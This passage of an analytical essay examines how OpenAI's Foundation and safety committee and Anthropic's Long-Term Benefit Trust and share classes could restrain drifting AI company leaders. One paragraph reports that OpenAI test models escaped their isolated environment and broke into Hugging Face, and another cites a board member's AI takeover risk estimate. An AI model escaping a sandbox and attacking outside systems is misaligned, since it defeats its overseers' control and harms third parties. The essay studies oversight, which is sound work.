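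The OpenAI case also fits the theory imperfectly. Fried and Reiter think the directors acted at least partly for safety, but WilmerHale found that product safety was not the reason. Any board, even one elected by investors, might dismiss a chief executive it believed was misleading it. It is also unclear whether the dismissal drove away the safety researchers. Sutskever said he left in 2024 because he had a new vision that suited a new company.

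A stronger objection is that neither board had much effective power. Investors could not vote out the directors, but Unilever could make its own deal with the licensee, and OpenAI's staff and Microsoft could threaten to take away most of what the board controlled. Fried and Reiter treat the damage to each mission as a cost of giving directors too much power, but the same facts are consistent with directors having too little to carry out what they had started.

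Both theories can be partly right. The directors could have mishandled a justified dismissal, and commercial interests could have defeated even a well-run one. But the theories imply different remedies. Letting investors remove the directors would restrain a reckless board, and it would also help a chief executive whose self-serving choices made investors rich. If the problem was poor preparation, a board can fix much of it without giving investors more power.

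### Preparing a dismissal that can hold

The directors needed better evidence before they voted, but collecting it might have alerted Altman. WilmerHale's later review took about three months, far too long to keep secret from a chief executive. A board could reduce this problem by permanently hiring its own lawyers to interview senior staff every year, so that an interview would reveal nothing about the board's intentions. If serious allegations emerged, the directors could suspend the chief executive on full pay while the lawyers investigated. Suspension is easier to reverse than dismissal, and it gives the accused a chance to answer. Sutskever drew a similar lesson when he called second-hand knowledge "an invitation for further investigation".

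A board also needs a successor whom staff and partners would accept. Murati was ready to serve temporarily, but OpenAI was only beginning its search for a permanent chief executive. That weekend the directors briefly discussed a merger in which Anthropic, a direct competitor, would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea and recalled that the other directors were much more supportive. Employees had little reason to expect stability after Altman's dismissal. A succession plan that the board updates every year would help, as long as the chief executive does not choose the candidate alone.

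Staff need reasons as well. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. The directors gave them a general statement about candor. Meanwhile, McCauley heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of the journalist Keach Hagey's reporting, the board failed to persuade executives and employees that Altman should go. A dismissal plan should therefore include documented examples that the directors can show to a major supplier shortly before the dismissal and to senior staff on the first day. Lawyers may advise saying less to avoid a lawsuit. Witnesses at the 2026 trial blamed the board's legal advice, but experts interviewed for *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* (Atkins, 2026) thought poor governance was the more likely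 cause.

Evidence and explanations may not persuade employees to accept a dismissal if they expect to lose a lot of money from it. After the crisis, OpenAI's new board added an anonymous hotline and strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy. These changes may help directors learn about misconduct, but they would not have reassured employees about the value of their shares.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* considers giving staff more shares if the company meets safety goals and fewer if it has accidents. Whoever measures safety would then have great influence over everyone's pay, and because the awards typically pay out after three years, they would do little to address dangers that take longer to appear. The chapter also discusses bonds that the company doesn't have to repay if it meets its social goals. If enough investors were willing to buy these bonds, the money could replace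 some of the shares in employees' pay.

A narrower change would make employees' share sales depend less on one leader. A company could agree with buyers in advance that they cannot cancel a purchase because the chief executive changes, though buyers would probably pay less on those terms. It could also hold smaller sales at regular intervals, so that no single sale matters as much. A stock market listing would also free employees from relying on one private sale, but they would still lose money if the share price fell on news of the dismissal. A chief executive whom investors consider irreplaceable would keep some protection from dismissal under any equity plan.

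## A nonprofit parent and a safety committee that can halt a release

OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 but could not make the dismissal last. In 2024 OpenAI set up a committee with the narrower power to hold back a model. Staff and investors have less reason to revolt over a late product than over the loss of their leader, so a halted release may be easier to sustain. The committee must still learn about a dangerous release in time, and its members must be willing to disappoint people they work with.

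### How the Foundation controls the company

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, and renamed its nonprofit parent the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation received about 26% of the company, a stake worth $130 billion, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Microsoft, employees and other investors hold the rest. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. If all of that money bought new shares, the Foundation's stake fell to about 22%, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign run by lawyers who opposed the restructuring.

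The Foundation's control comes from a special class of shares, Class N, and does not depend on these percentages. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI sets out the powers these shares carry. As long as the Foundation holds them, it has the sole power to appoint the company's directors. It can also remove directors, though the memorandum does not call that power "sole". If other shareholders can remove a director too, the Foundation still chooses the replacement.

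The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself, or create most kinds of new shares that vote on directors. Altman therefore cannot give himself the kind of control Mark Zuckerberg has at Meta unless the Foundation agrees.

The company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security matters. On other matters they may balance the two, as directors of a PBC normally do. This rule means a leader can't justify a quick release as a duty to shareholders. But the mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and a leader could still use it to defend a hasty release by arguing that a less careful rival would otherwise reach AGI first.

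The restructuring also removed a cap on investors' returns, so investors and staff could gain more from commercial success. Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, doubts that such caps achieve much. Large technology companies often invest for early access to technology rather than for profit, and owners whose gains are capped may become less willing to give up money now for a safer product later.

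### What the attorneys general can enforce

State attorneys general supervise charities. Delaware's attorney general represents the people a charity is meant to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity". The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) says that OpenAI first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. OpenAI changed the plan after Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California intervened. Both later agreed not to object in return for commitments from OpenAI.

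No chief executive could undo these commitments alone, but the Foundation's board could give up several of them as long as it told California's attorney general.

| Protection | Who could give it up | What the attorney general receives |
|---|---|---|
| The Foundation's sole right to appoint directors | The Foundation's board | 21 days' notice |
| The company's stated mission | The company, with the Foundation's approval | 21 days' notice |
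| The safety committee's authority | The Foundation's board | Advance notice, with no set period |
| The contract giving the committee a right of approval | The Foundation and the company | A prompt copy of any material amendment |

The attorney general cannot veto the change, so he would have to use the 21 days' notice to talk OpenAI out of it or to prepare a lawsuit. He can hire experts at the Foundation's expense, and a notice that leaves out required information does not count. Neither side can end the agreement alone, and the directors who dismissed Altman had no comparable agreement to back them.

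The arrangement depends on the attorney general's willingness to confront a large local employer, and a state that wants a company to stay has a reason to be lenient with it. The California Attorney General's memorandum opens with a statement that OpenAI brings the state thousands of jobs and over a billion dollars a year, and the first commitment it lists is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters in California.

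By September 2026, Not For Private Gain knew of no amendment to the company's charter and no event that would have required notice. OpenAI reportedly plans to list on the stock market in 2027 or sooner, which would be a harder test of the safeguards. The campaign wants OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's Class N powers and the committee's contract will survive the listing.

### What Musk v. OpenAI left undecided

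Elon Musk's lawsuit could have produced a ruling on whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. His lawyers argued that his $38 million in early donations had created a charitable trust and that OpenAI's turn to profit breached it. One of them, Steven Molo, told the jury the Foundation was only nominally in charge of the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*.

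The jury's finding that Musk had sued too late was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026) and dismissed the claims "as untimely" (Fortune, 2026). The restructuring therefore stands, though Musk said he would appeal (The Free Press Journal). Because the verdict was about timing, it is not evidence that the Foundation has real control.

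The case also shows a weakness in relying on donors to sue. OpenAI argued that Musk had three years to bring a claim for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Self-serving drift is gradual, so a donor may not recognise it until the deadline has passed. The attorneys general are better placed to notice it, because California's attorney general can meet members of a Foundation board committee twice a year and senior people from the company every quarter.

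### From a finished model to a release

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board. Its chair, Zico Kolter, directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Altman left the committee in 2024. In November 2025 it had four members, including Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once led US Cyber Command, according to *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025). Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined in September 2026.

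Under OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group gives advice, and chief executive Sam Altman or someone he designates makes the decision. The safety committee can still require more safeguards or halt the release, even if the model meets the framework's standards.

It is unclear whether a release needs the committee's approval. A power to halt a release works as a veto, so if Altman decides to release a model, it goes out unless the committee acts. But the memorandum also promises the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, which suggests that the model can't go out until the committee agrees.

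The contract between the Foundation and the company should settle the question, but by September 2026 OpenAI had not published it or the 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority. The Preparedness Framework doesn't settle it either, because OpenAI last revised it in April 2025, before the restructuring. Kolter has testified about a "final review" of models, so the committee seems to examine at least some of them before release.

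The difference between a veto and a right of approval matters most if a leader has drifted. If the committee has only a veto, such a leader gains by telling it little or telling it late, whereas a right of approval requires the leader to tell it enough to win its consent. But the right covers only actions "relating to safety and security". OpenAI has not publicly explained which actions those are, so a leader in a hurry could avoid seeking approval for a new model by describing it as a routine update.

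Some dangers also arise before anyone proposes a release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but advised that stopping it "was not required". It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs. The committee oversees safety practices in "model development and deployment", which seems broad enough to include testing, but the only halt the memorandum mentions is of a release. OpenAI has since said the committee will oversee its investigation of the incident.

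### The committee's record so far

In 2025, Kolter would not tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever delayed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. In May 2026, he testified that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more information had delayed other models, and that nobody had pushed back.

This is the best evidence that the committee has some effect, but it does not show that the committee could stop a release Altman badly wanted. The public does not know which models Kolter meant, how long they waited, or whether the executives would have waited anyway. The lack of resistance could mean that executives respect the committee, or that it has asked only for delays they could easily accept. There is no public record of it refusing a release outright.

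In August 2026, OpenAI suspended some training and testing of its Astra models after deciding that they might have critical hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) presents the pause as one of several ways in which OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing down without stopping. Not For Private Gain treats it as an application of the Preparedness Framework. Neither account attributes the pause to an order from the safety committee.

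When the committee blocks a release, the chief executive loses only time, whereas the Brazilian mayors risked losing office or being prosecuted. The chief executive therefore has little reason to stop proposing bad releases, and the committee's members, who are all part-time, have to catch each one.

### Who appoints, who pays and who shares the leader's circle

People who check a leader are independent to the extent that the leader has no say in appointing them, they do not depend on the leader or the company for money, and they do not belong to the leader's circle. A director can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others.

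OpenAI does poorly on appointments. The Foundation's board chooses its own members and appoints the company's directors, who can dismiss Altman. Altman has only one vote on each board, but he can help choose the people who will judge him. Not For Private Gain listed ten Foundation directors in September 2026, and all but Kolter were also directors of the company. If the Foundation's board considered removing the company's board, nearly every member would be voting on their own removal.

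The committee has the same problem on a smaller scale. The Verge Today's *Openai independent safety board stop model releases* compared it to Meta's Oversight Board, which can overrule some of Meta's decisions about what users post. None of the Oversight Board's members sit on Meta's board of directors.

Not For Private Gain counts six of the ten directors as having commercial links to OpenAI or its market, though some of these links are probably weak. Robin Vince runs BNY, a large bank that buys OpenAI's services and could presumably manage without them. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, has more reason to want new models soon, because he also runs Sierra, a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. The board of OpenAI's for-profit company itself decides which outside relationships compromise a director's independence.

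The Foundation's wealth would put pressure on directors even if none of them had such links. At the March 2026 valuation, a 10% fall in the company's value would cost the Foundation about $19 billion to $22 billion, and the Foundation had planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. A director could sincerely believe that the money would do more good than delaying a release.

The Foundation also relies on the company for help with oversight. It made its first full-time hires in March 2026, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that any Foundation staff work on overseeing the company. This is partly the Foundation's choice, because the memorandum requires the company to provide the staff and resources the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and gives the Foundation's board the last word if they disagree. Taylor testified that the company is the part of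 OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization". A board with that view is unlikely to ask for a team of investigators.

Kolter and Christiano come closest to passing the third part of the test. The California Attorney General's memorandum bars Kolter, the committee's chair, from the company's board but lets him attend board meetings and receive the information directors regularly get. He can therefore follow the company's plans without sharing responsibility for its profits. He has known OpenAI's founders for years and went to the company's launch party in 2015, but he has a career elsewhere.

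Christiano's record makes him look less independent. From 2017 to 2021 he led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. The OpenAI Foundation appointed him about seven weeks before its deadline for adding a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board. He attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer. He also advises the US government's AI testing center, where he will not work on matters involving OpenAI.

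Christiano's public statements are better evidence of his independence than his résumé is. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Two months later he said of AI companies' work on better algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Helen Toner's criticism of OpenAI put her board seat in question in 2023. If Christiano can keep speaking like this and keep his seat, OpenAI will have become more tolerant of dissent, though he would still be only one member of a committee.

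### How much restraint to expect

Weiss gives two reasons to expect little from outsiders with formal control. The first is that founders, investors and suppliers keep their leverage whatever the formal rules are, and this kind of leverage helped to reverse Altman's dismissal. It matters less when a single release is halted, because OpenAI could normally survive that.

Weiss's second reason is that outsiders may know too little to make better safety decisions than insiders. Kolter and Christiano are both experts in machine learning, so this committee is probably shorter on time and staff than on knowledge.

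Other scholars see real gains. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the public better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants. But she worried about the overlapping boards because "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Fried and Reiter, who worry that such directors may do too much, also take the Foundation's powers seriously.

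Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, called the outcome a "substantial improvement" on the original proposal, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission (*Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring*, 2025). This praise is credible because the campaign had little reason to flatter OpenAI, which had subpoenaed one of the campaign's lawyers, Nathan Calvin. But the original proposal is a low standard, and the campaign considers the new safeguards notably weaker than those OpenAI had before it restructured.

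A leader who had drifted toward self-serving choices would find it hard to abolish the committee openly. Altman, for example, would need the support of most of the Foundation's directors, and the Foundation would have to give the attorney general 21 days' notice. It would be easier to weaken the committee by defining safety decisions narrowly, leaving it without staff, or filling vacancies with sympathetic people, none of which clearly requires notice. The Foundation could make this harder by publishing the committee's contract, hiring investigators who report only to Kolter, and letting someone outside OpenAI choose some of the members.

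## A trust that elects most of the board

Nearly all of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company they supervise. Anthropic keeps its overseers and its board separate. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust own no Anthropic shares, and they elect four of the company's seven directors. But since Anthropic went public in November 2026, its seven co-founders have controlled a majority of the general shareholder vote. Whether the trust could restrain them depends on what the trustees and the co-founders can each decide by vote, and on who can override the trust.

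### From the 2023 design to four of seven seats

Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation when it announced the trust in 2023, so its directors could lawfully weigh the public interest against profit. But Anthropic argued that the legal form does not make directors answerable to the public or give them a reason to side with it. Under the trust, most directors have to satisfy trustees with no financial stake in the company to keep their seats.

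The trust gradually gained the power to elect most of Anthropic's board. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by the lawyers who drafted the arrangement, explains that a special class of shares would let the trustees elect a growing number of directors. The trustees have had the right to elect four of the seven directors since February 2026, as Zinner reported in *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026).

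The trustees choose directors and give advice. Anthropic says in its prospectus that they have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, which says the trust can block major decisions.

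In *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), a blogger who goes by the name loops offers a possible explanation. The blogger found that Anthropic must tell the trust in advance about certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. The trustees could then ask the directors they elected to vote against the action. If the blocking power amounts to no more than this, it works only when those directors agree with the trustees or the trustees can replace them in time.

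### Who chooses the trustees

The trust has five positions. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, joined in July 2026, and the Harvard astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October. Anthropic lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise it wants in trustees, but none of these four became known for work in it. Mowshowitz calls the trust a body for good governance, not for AI safety. They may be capable of recognising a self-serving executive, but they would need technical help to judge whether a model is dangerous.

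Existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote. Terms last one year, and trustees can renew them without limit. Anthropic says the trustees consult the company about new members, and Zinner reports that they must give advance notice to the board's nominating committee. Daniela Amodei, a co-founder who is Anthropic's president and chairs its board, sits on that committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, stock exchange rules normally require independent directors on such a committee, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls most of the board. A founder can therefore learn who the next trustee may be and object before the appointment, though advance notice doesn't give her the power to block it.

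The founders also helped to choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, the legal scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, called relying on five people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' involvement could either preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. Because trustees choose their successors, that first selection could influence the trust's membership for a long time.

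### What an empty seat costs

Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, took one of the four board seats that the trust fills in mid-April 2026. Jay Kreps, who held another, resigned in May, and the trust had not replaced him by October 7. The trust therefore seems to have had all four directors in place for a few weeks at most between mid-April and October 7.

With the seat empty, the trust had elected three of the six directors. The other three included Dario and Daniela Amodei. Under the charter in force in early October, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. He could therefore have won a vote that divided the board between these two groups, even though the trust had the right to elect a majority.

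The timing makes the open seat more serious, because the trust was below strength during one of the most important changes to the company's rules since its creation. In August, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported plans to give the founders extra votes for the first time, and by late September Anthropic was asking shareholders to approve them. Nothing suggests that the founders kept the seat open or that a fourth director would have opposed the plans.

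The trust has also had trouble filling its own positions. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Stubbs took one of two open seats when he joined. The other had been open since August and was still empty when Anthropic issued its final prospectus in November. The charter could make delay less harmful by giving an absent director's vote to the remaining directors the trust elected.

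### Five classes of shares

Class A is the ordinary stock. Investors bought 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each in the public offering (Anthropic, 2026). Existing shareholders sold about $2 billion of these, according to Zinner, and Anthropic sold the rest. Class A shares together can never have more than 49.9% of the general vote, and Anthropic warns buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome".

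Each co-founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price. A co-founder who gave away the pledged 80% would still have about $4 billion, so the pledge reduces but does not remove the temptation to put money first. Giving away shares also does not always mean giving away votes. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities through proxies that the charities cannot revoke.

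Amazon holds 14.6% of the company's stock and Google 13.4%, all in Class N, which has almost no votes. Seven companies, most of them suppliers of chips or computing capacity, bought another $26 billion of Class N shares alongside the public offering. Class N shares generally become Class A shares, and gain votes, when a holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer.

These companies have other kinds of leverage. Zinner notes that suppliers' contracts determine when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent, though he adds that this does not show that any supplier has used these rights. Google can also tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, which Anthropic has kept secret. Microsoft had no vote at OpenAI in 2023, but its leverage helped Sam Altman return to the company.

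The trust's single Class T share lets the trustees elect and remove four directors, and it has no expiry date. Zinner reports that one of the four seats requires an additional approval. Who gives that approval matters, because without that seat the trust would be sure of only three of the seven directors.

Employees' Class E shares carry votes on what Popular AI calls "specified protections". Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) relayed an earlier report in which people familiar with the plan described these as tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. Employees who join a competitor lose their Class E shares.

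### The founders' single share

Class F consists of a single share, which carries 50.1% of the general vote but no claim on profits. The general vote elects the three directors whom the trust does not choose. The co-founders hold the share through a company whose members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. They keep their 50.1% even if they sell their own stock or Anthropic issues more, and they can also vote their Class A shares.

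A majority of the remaining founders decides how to vote the share. If they cannot reach a majority, its votes follow the Class A vote. Suppose a fraction *a* of Class A votes favors a proposal. The total in favor is then

0.501*a* + 0.499*a* = *a*

The Class A shareholders therefore decide the matter alone. This keeps a deadlock from paralyzing the company and gives the founders a reason to settle their differences. But if the founders deadlocked over slowing down for safety, investors would largely decide any shareholder vote on the matter, even though the structure is supposed to resist their pressure.

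The share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders left in its holding company, and their extra voting power then passes to ordinary shareholders. Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic goes public*, thinks this could happen in five years or in thirty. Until then, control can become more concentrated as founders leave, because four must agree while all seven remain, but two are enough when only three are left. If the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei were among the last three, they could control the general vote together.

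After the share lapses, the board will divide into three groups whose members serve staggered three-year terms. KSL notes that companies once used staggered terms to slow hostile takeovers. Ordinary shareholders would therefore need several years to replace the directors they elect, and the trust would still choose the majority.

Anthropic defends the founders' share by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". In a letter to investors, which Vonk summarises, the founders also reserve the option to move more slowly for safety, even if this puts the company at a competitive disadvantage. Their example is a model that they first held back from wide release because of its hacking abilities. This shows that they have been willing to delay a product, but they did so before they had the extra votes, so it is weak evidence that they needed those votes.

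### Who can override the trust

Accounts of the override rules differ partly because Anthropic has rewritten its charter. The 85% threshold in some older accounts comes from an earlier version. According to an automated check of that version on Longterm Wiki, from November 2025 there were two ways to amend the charter's provisions on the trust. One required 85% of the voting power, and the other depended on 75% of the founders' voting stock.

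In June 2026, Fortune (2026) wrote that a supermajority of investors could end the arrangement, following Fried and Reiter's paper on AI governance. But loops found no such power in the charter that Anthropic adopted in September. That charter allowed the Class T share to become an ordinary share only if the trust and supermajorities of several classes of shareholders consented. So loops reasoned that any way to dissolve the trust without its consent had to be in the trust's own agreement, which was still secret.

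Anthropic published that agreement on October 26. Rijo lists it and the founders' agreement as Exhibits 99.1 and 99.2 to the company's filing. After reading the filing, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them.

| Rules in force | Who could override the trust | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier charter, from November 2025 | Holders of 85% of the votes, or a route that depended on 75% of the founders' voting stock | Longterm Wiki |
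| Before the September charter | A supermajority of investors | Fortune |
| September 2026 charter | Nobody without the trust's consent, unless the trust agreement allowed it | loops |
| After the listing | Founders and employees together | Mowshowitz |

Mowshowitz's reading is plausible because it gives the employees' votes on "specified protections" an obvious use. It also implies that the founders cannot overrule the trust alone, despite their 50.1%. The exact majority depends on the two exhibits and the new charter, and the 85% figure may have changed in the rewriting. Anthropic's filing also allows for the Class T share to disappear, in order to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". If that happened, the trust would no longer choose directors, though the directors would still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public benefit purpose.

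Giving employees a role is better than letting the founders act alone, but employees are not fully independent of them. Executives decide who gets hired and promoted, and many employees own shares whose value depends on the company's commercial success. Most of OpenAI's employees sided with Altman against its board in 2023. Employees who leave Anthropic for a competitor in protest also lose their votes, which might have helped stop the founders. A secret ballot would help, as would letting departing employees keep their votes for a year.

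### The claim that the trust is powerless

AI Lab Watch, a website that assesses AI companies' safety practices, argued before the listing that the trust might be powerless. Stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish it, and Anthropic had not published the details. The website also said Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

The complaint about secrecy was fair for about three years, but publication of the agreement has largely answered it. The rest of the argument still partly holds after the listing. Outside stockholders no longer seem to be the main threat to the trust, but the trust has not yet won a public dispute with the founders, who now have more votes than before.

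The trust's choice of directors is the best evidence of its influence. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, is the board's lead independent director, and Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell make up its safety and risk committee. The trust appears to have elected all three. If so, its appointees hold the positions where safety concerns should first reach the board. All three have spent their careers outside Anthropic, which makes them less dependent on it, though Narasimhan also has a very large company to run.

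The trust also kept its four seats through a record-breaking stock market listing, when the company had a strong reason to make itself more attractive to investors. This is only modest evidence that the trust is strong, because the founders may have wanted to keep it. The trust also protects them from investors, and they have never publicly tried to remove it.

Trustees might also influence decisions through private advice. They have no duty to file publicly, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether they disagree respectfully or are uninterested. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a commentary from the trust, and a report is due every year. Trustees could use the commentary to list the matters on which they advised the company and say how often it followed their advice.

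### If one founder drifts

The design would work best if Dario Amodei began to put his own status ahead of safety while the other founders did not. The trust's four directors could dismiss him as chief executive without any founder's vote, and the other founders could use their share to deny him re-election to the board. Altman faced only the risk of dismissal at OpenAI, and Mark Zuckerberg faces neither risk at Meta.

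The plan could still fail if the trust left a seat empty. The trust's three directors could not outvote the other three unless one of those three joined them or a conflicted chief executive abstained. The directors would also need evidence. Daniela Amodei would be chairing a board that was considering whether to dismiss her brother, so the directors could ask Hastings to lead those discussions.

Even a valid dismissal might be reversed if the staff threatened to leave or revenue fell far enough to put Google's funding at risk, because the directors would then face much the same pressure as OpenAI's board did in 2023. Anthropic's structure gives its directors clearer formal power than OpenAI's had, and perhaps some allies among the other founders, but it does not let them make employees accept a new leader.

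### If most founders drift together

Four founders who had drifted toward self-serving choices could choose three directors and win almost any general shareholder vote. The trust would still elect the other four directors, who could in principle refuse to support the founders' plans and replace the founders who were executives.

Requiring four founders to agree helps most if they drift independently. Suppose, for illustration, that each founder has a 20% chance of drifting. The chance that at least four of the seven drift is then about 3%. If only three founders remain, the chance that at least two drift is about 10%. But these founders work together, face the same competitors and became rich from the same shares. If the same pressures changed them all at once, the chance that most of them would drift would be close to 20%, however many remained.

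The employees then become decisive. Under Mowshowitz's reading, the founders could not override the trust if employees sided with it, but if employees sided with the founders, the trust could lose its majority just when the company needed it. Employees are most likely to resist an open grab for power or money. They may be less likely to resist when founders present a risky decision as necessary to beat a careless rival, especially if it also raises the share price.

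Founders who have drifted toward self-serving choices might weaken the trust's oversight without overriding anyone. They could use their advance notice of appointments to argue against trustees they find difficult, or give the trust's directors less information. Neither step would require a vote, and outsiders might not notice for years.

### If the trustees drift

Anthropic (2026) stresses that trustees hold no equity in the company. This removes the most obvious temptation, but trustees could still become attached to their status or the founders' approval, or hope for a job at the company. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. There is no evidence that the prospect of a job affected his judgment as a trustee. But British MPs who joined company boards were in a similar position, and an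 executive job can be worth a great deal to a trustee who holds no equity. Banning trustees from working for Anthropic for two or three years after they leave the trust would remove most of this incentive.

Annual terms offer limited protection because the trustees decide whether to renew them. A majority that had drifted toward self-serving choices could keep its friends and replace its critics. Investors could not vote the trustees out, and the founders could stop them from electing most of the board only by using whatever override the rules allow.

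This is the best argument for having an override. Making the override easier to use protects the company from trustees who have drifted, but it also leaves the trust more exposed to founders who have drifted. The override's value also depends on how many founders remain. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough of them have left, and few people may then be able to challenge it.

Anthropic could reduce the conflict by requiring several months' public notice and written reasons before an override took effect. The delay would make the override of little use to founders in a hurry to release a model, but trustees who had drifted would probably still be in office when it took effect.

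## What a public benefit charter requires and who can enforce it

Anthropic's charter would still commit its directors to a public benefit even if the company's founders and employees took away the Long-Term Benefit Trust's power to choose directors. OpenAI's commercial business is also a public benefit corporation. This commitment covers everything the board decides, whoever holds the votes, so it could be a useful last defence against a leader who has drifted toward self-serving choices. But it restrains a leader only if somebody can enforce it, and very few people can.

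### Three interests with no ranking

Both companies are incorporated in Delaware, which created the PBC in 2013. The rules take up only a few pages, in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter. A PBC's charter must name at least one specific public benefit. The board must then weigh three things against each other:

- stockholders' financial interests
- "the best interests of those materially affected by the corporation's conduct"
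- the public benefit named in the charter

The law does not rank these interests or limit how much of one a board may give up for another. The named benefit can also be very broad. Anthropic promised in its 2021 charter to develop AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", according to documents described by Willison (2026). The company has since changed this to "the long-term benefit of humanity". Neither version would help a court decide whether a particular release was too hasty.

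Directors also get strong protection from a safe harbor, a rule that shields anyone who meets its conditions from liability. A balancing decision satisfies their duties to the company and its stockholders if it is "both informed and disinterested" and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

Two further provisions strengthen this protection. First, owning the company's stock does not count as a conflict of interest unless it would also count as one at an ordinary company. Each Anthropic co-founder held shares worth about $20 billion at the offering price, so a release that raised the share price by 5% would make each about $1 billion richer. Dario Amodei would not lose his protection as a director just because he held those shares, though most people would call that a conflict between private wealth and public safety.

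Second, when a director has no conflict of interest, failing to balance the three interests does not count as bad faith or disloyalty unless the charter provides otherwise. Delaware companies can excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith or disloyalty, so a director who balances the interests badly may owe no damages.

### Who can sue

A PBC must give its stockholders a statement at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The board sets the objectives, chooses the standards for measuring progress and assesses the results. The law does not require the company to publish the statement or have an outsider check it, though Anthropic publishes a report.

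Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and they must own, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, 2% would cost about $17 billion. At Anthropic's offering price, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares, which a small charity or a group of a few employees could own. Going public therefore made the duty much easier to enforce at Anthropic, and it would do the same at OpenAI.

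The OpenAI Foundation easily owns enough shares to sue, but it would have little need to because it can appoint new directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust seems unable to sue under this rule because its single share is less than 2% of the total and worth less than $2 million.

People outside the company cannot enforce the balancing duty. If hackers used a hastily released model to attack a hospital, the hospital might have a claim for negligence, but it could not sue the board for neglecting humanity's interests. The blogger jeanne-s (2026) points out that the stockholders who can sue on those grounds have strong financial reasons not to, because they would be trying to stop a profitable release that makes them richer.

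### How the charter widens a leader's discretion

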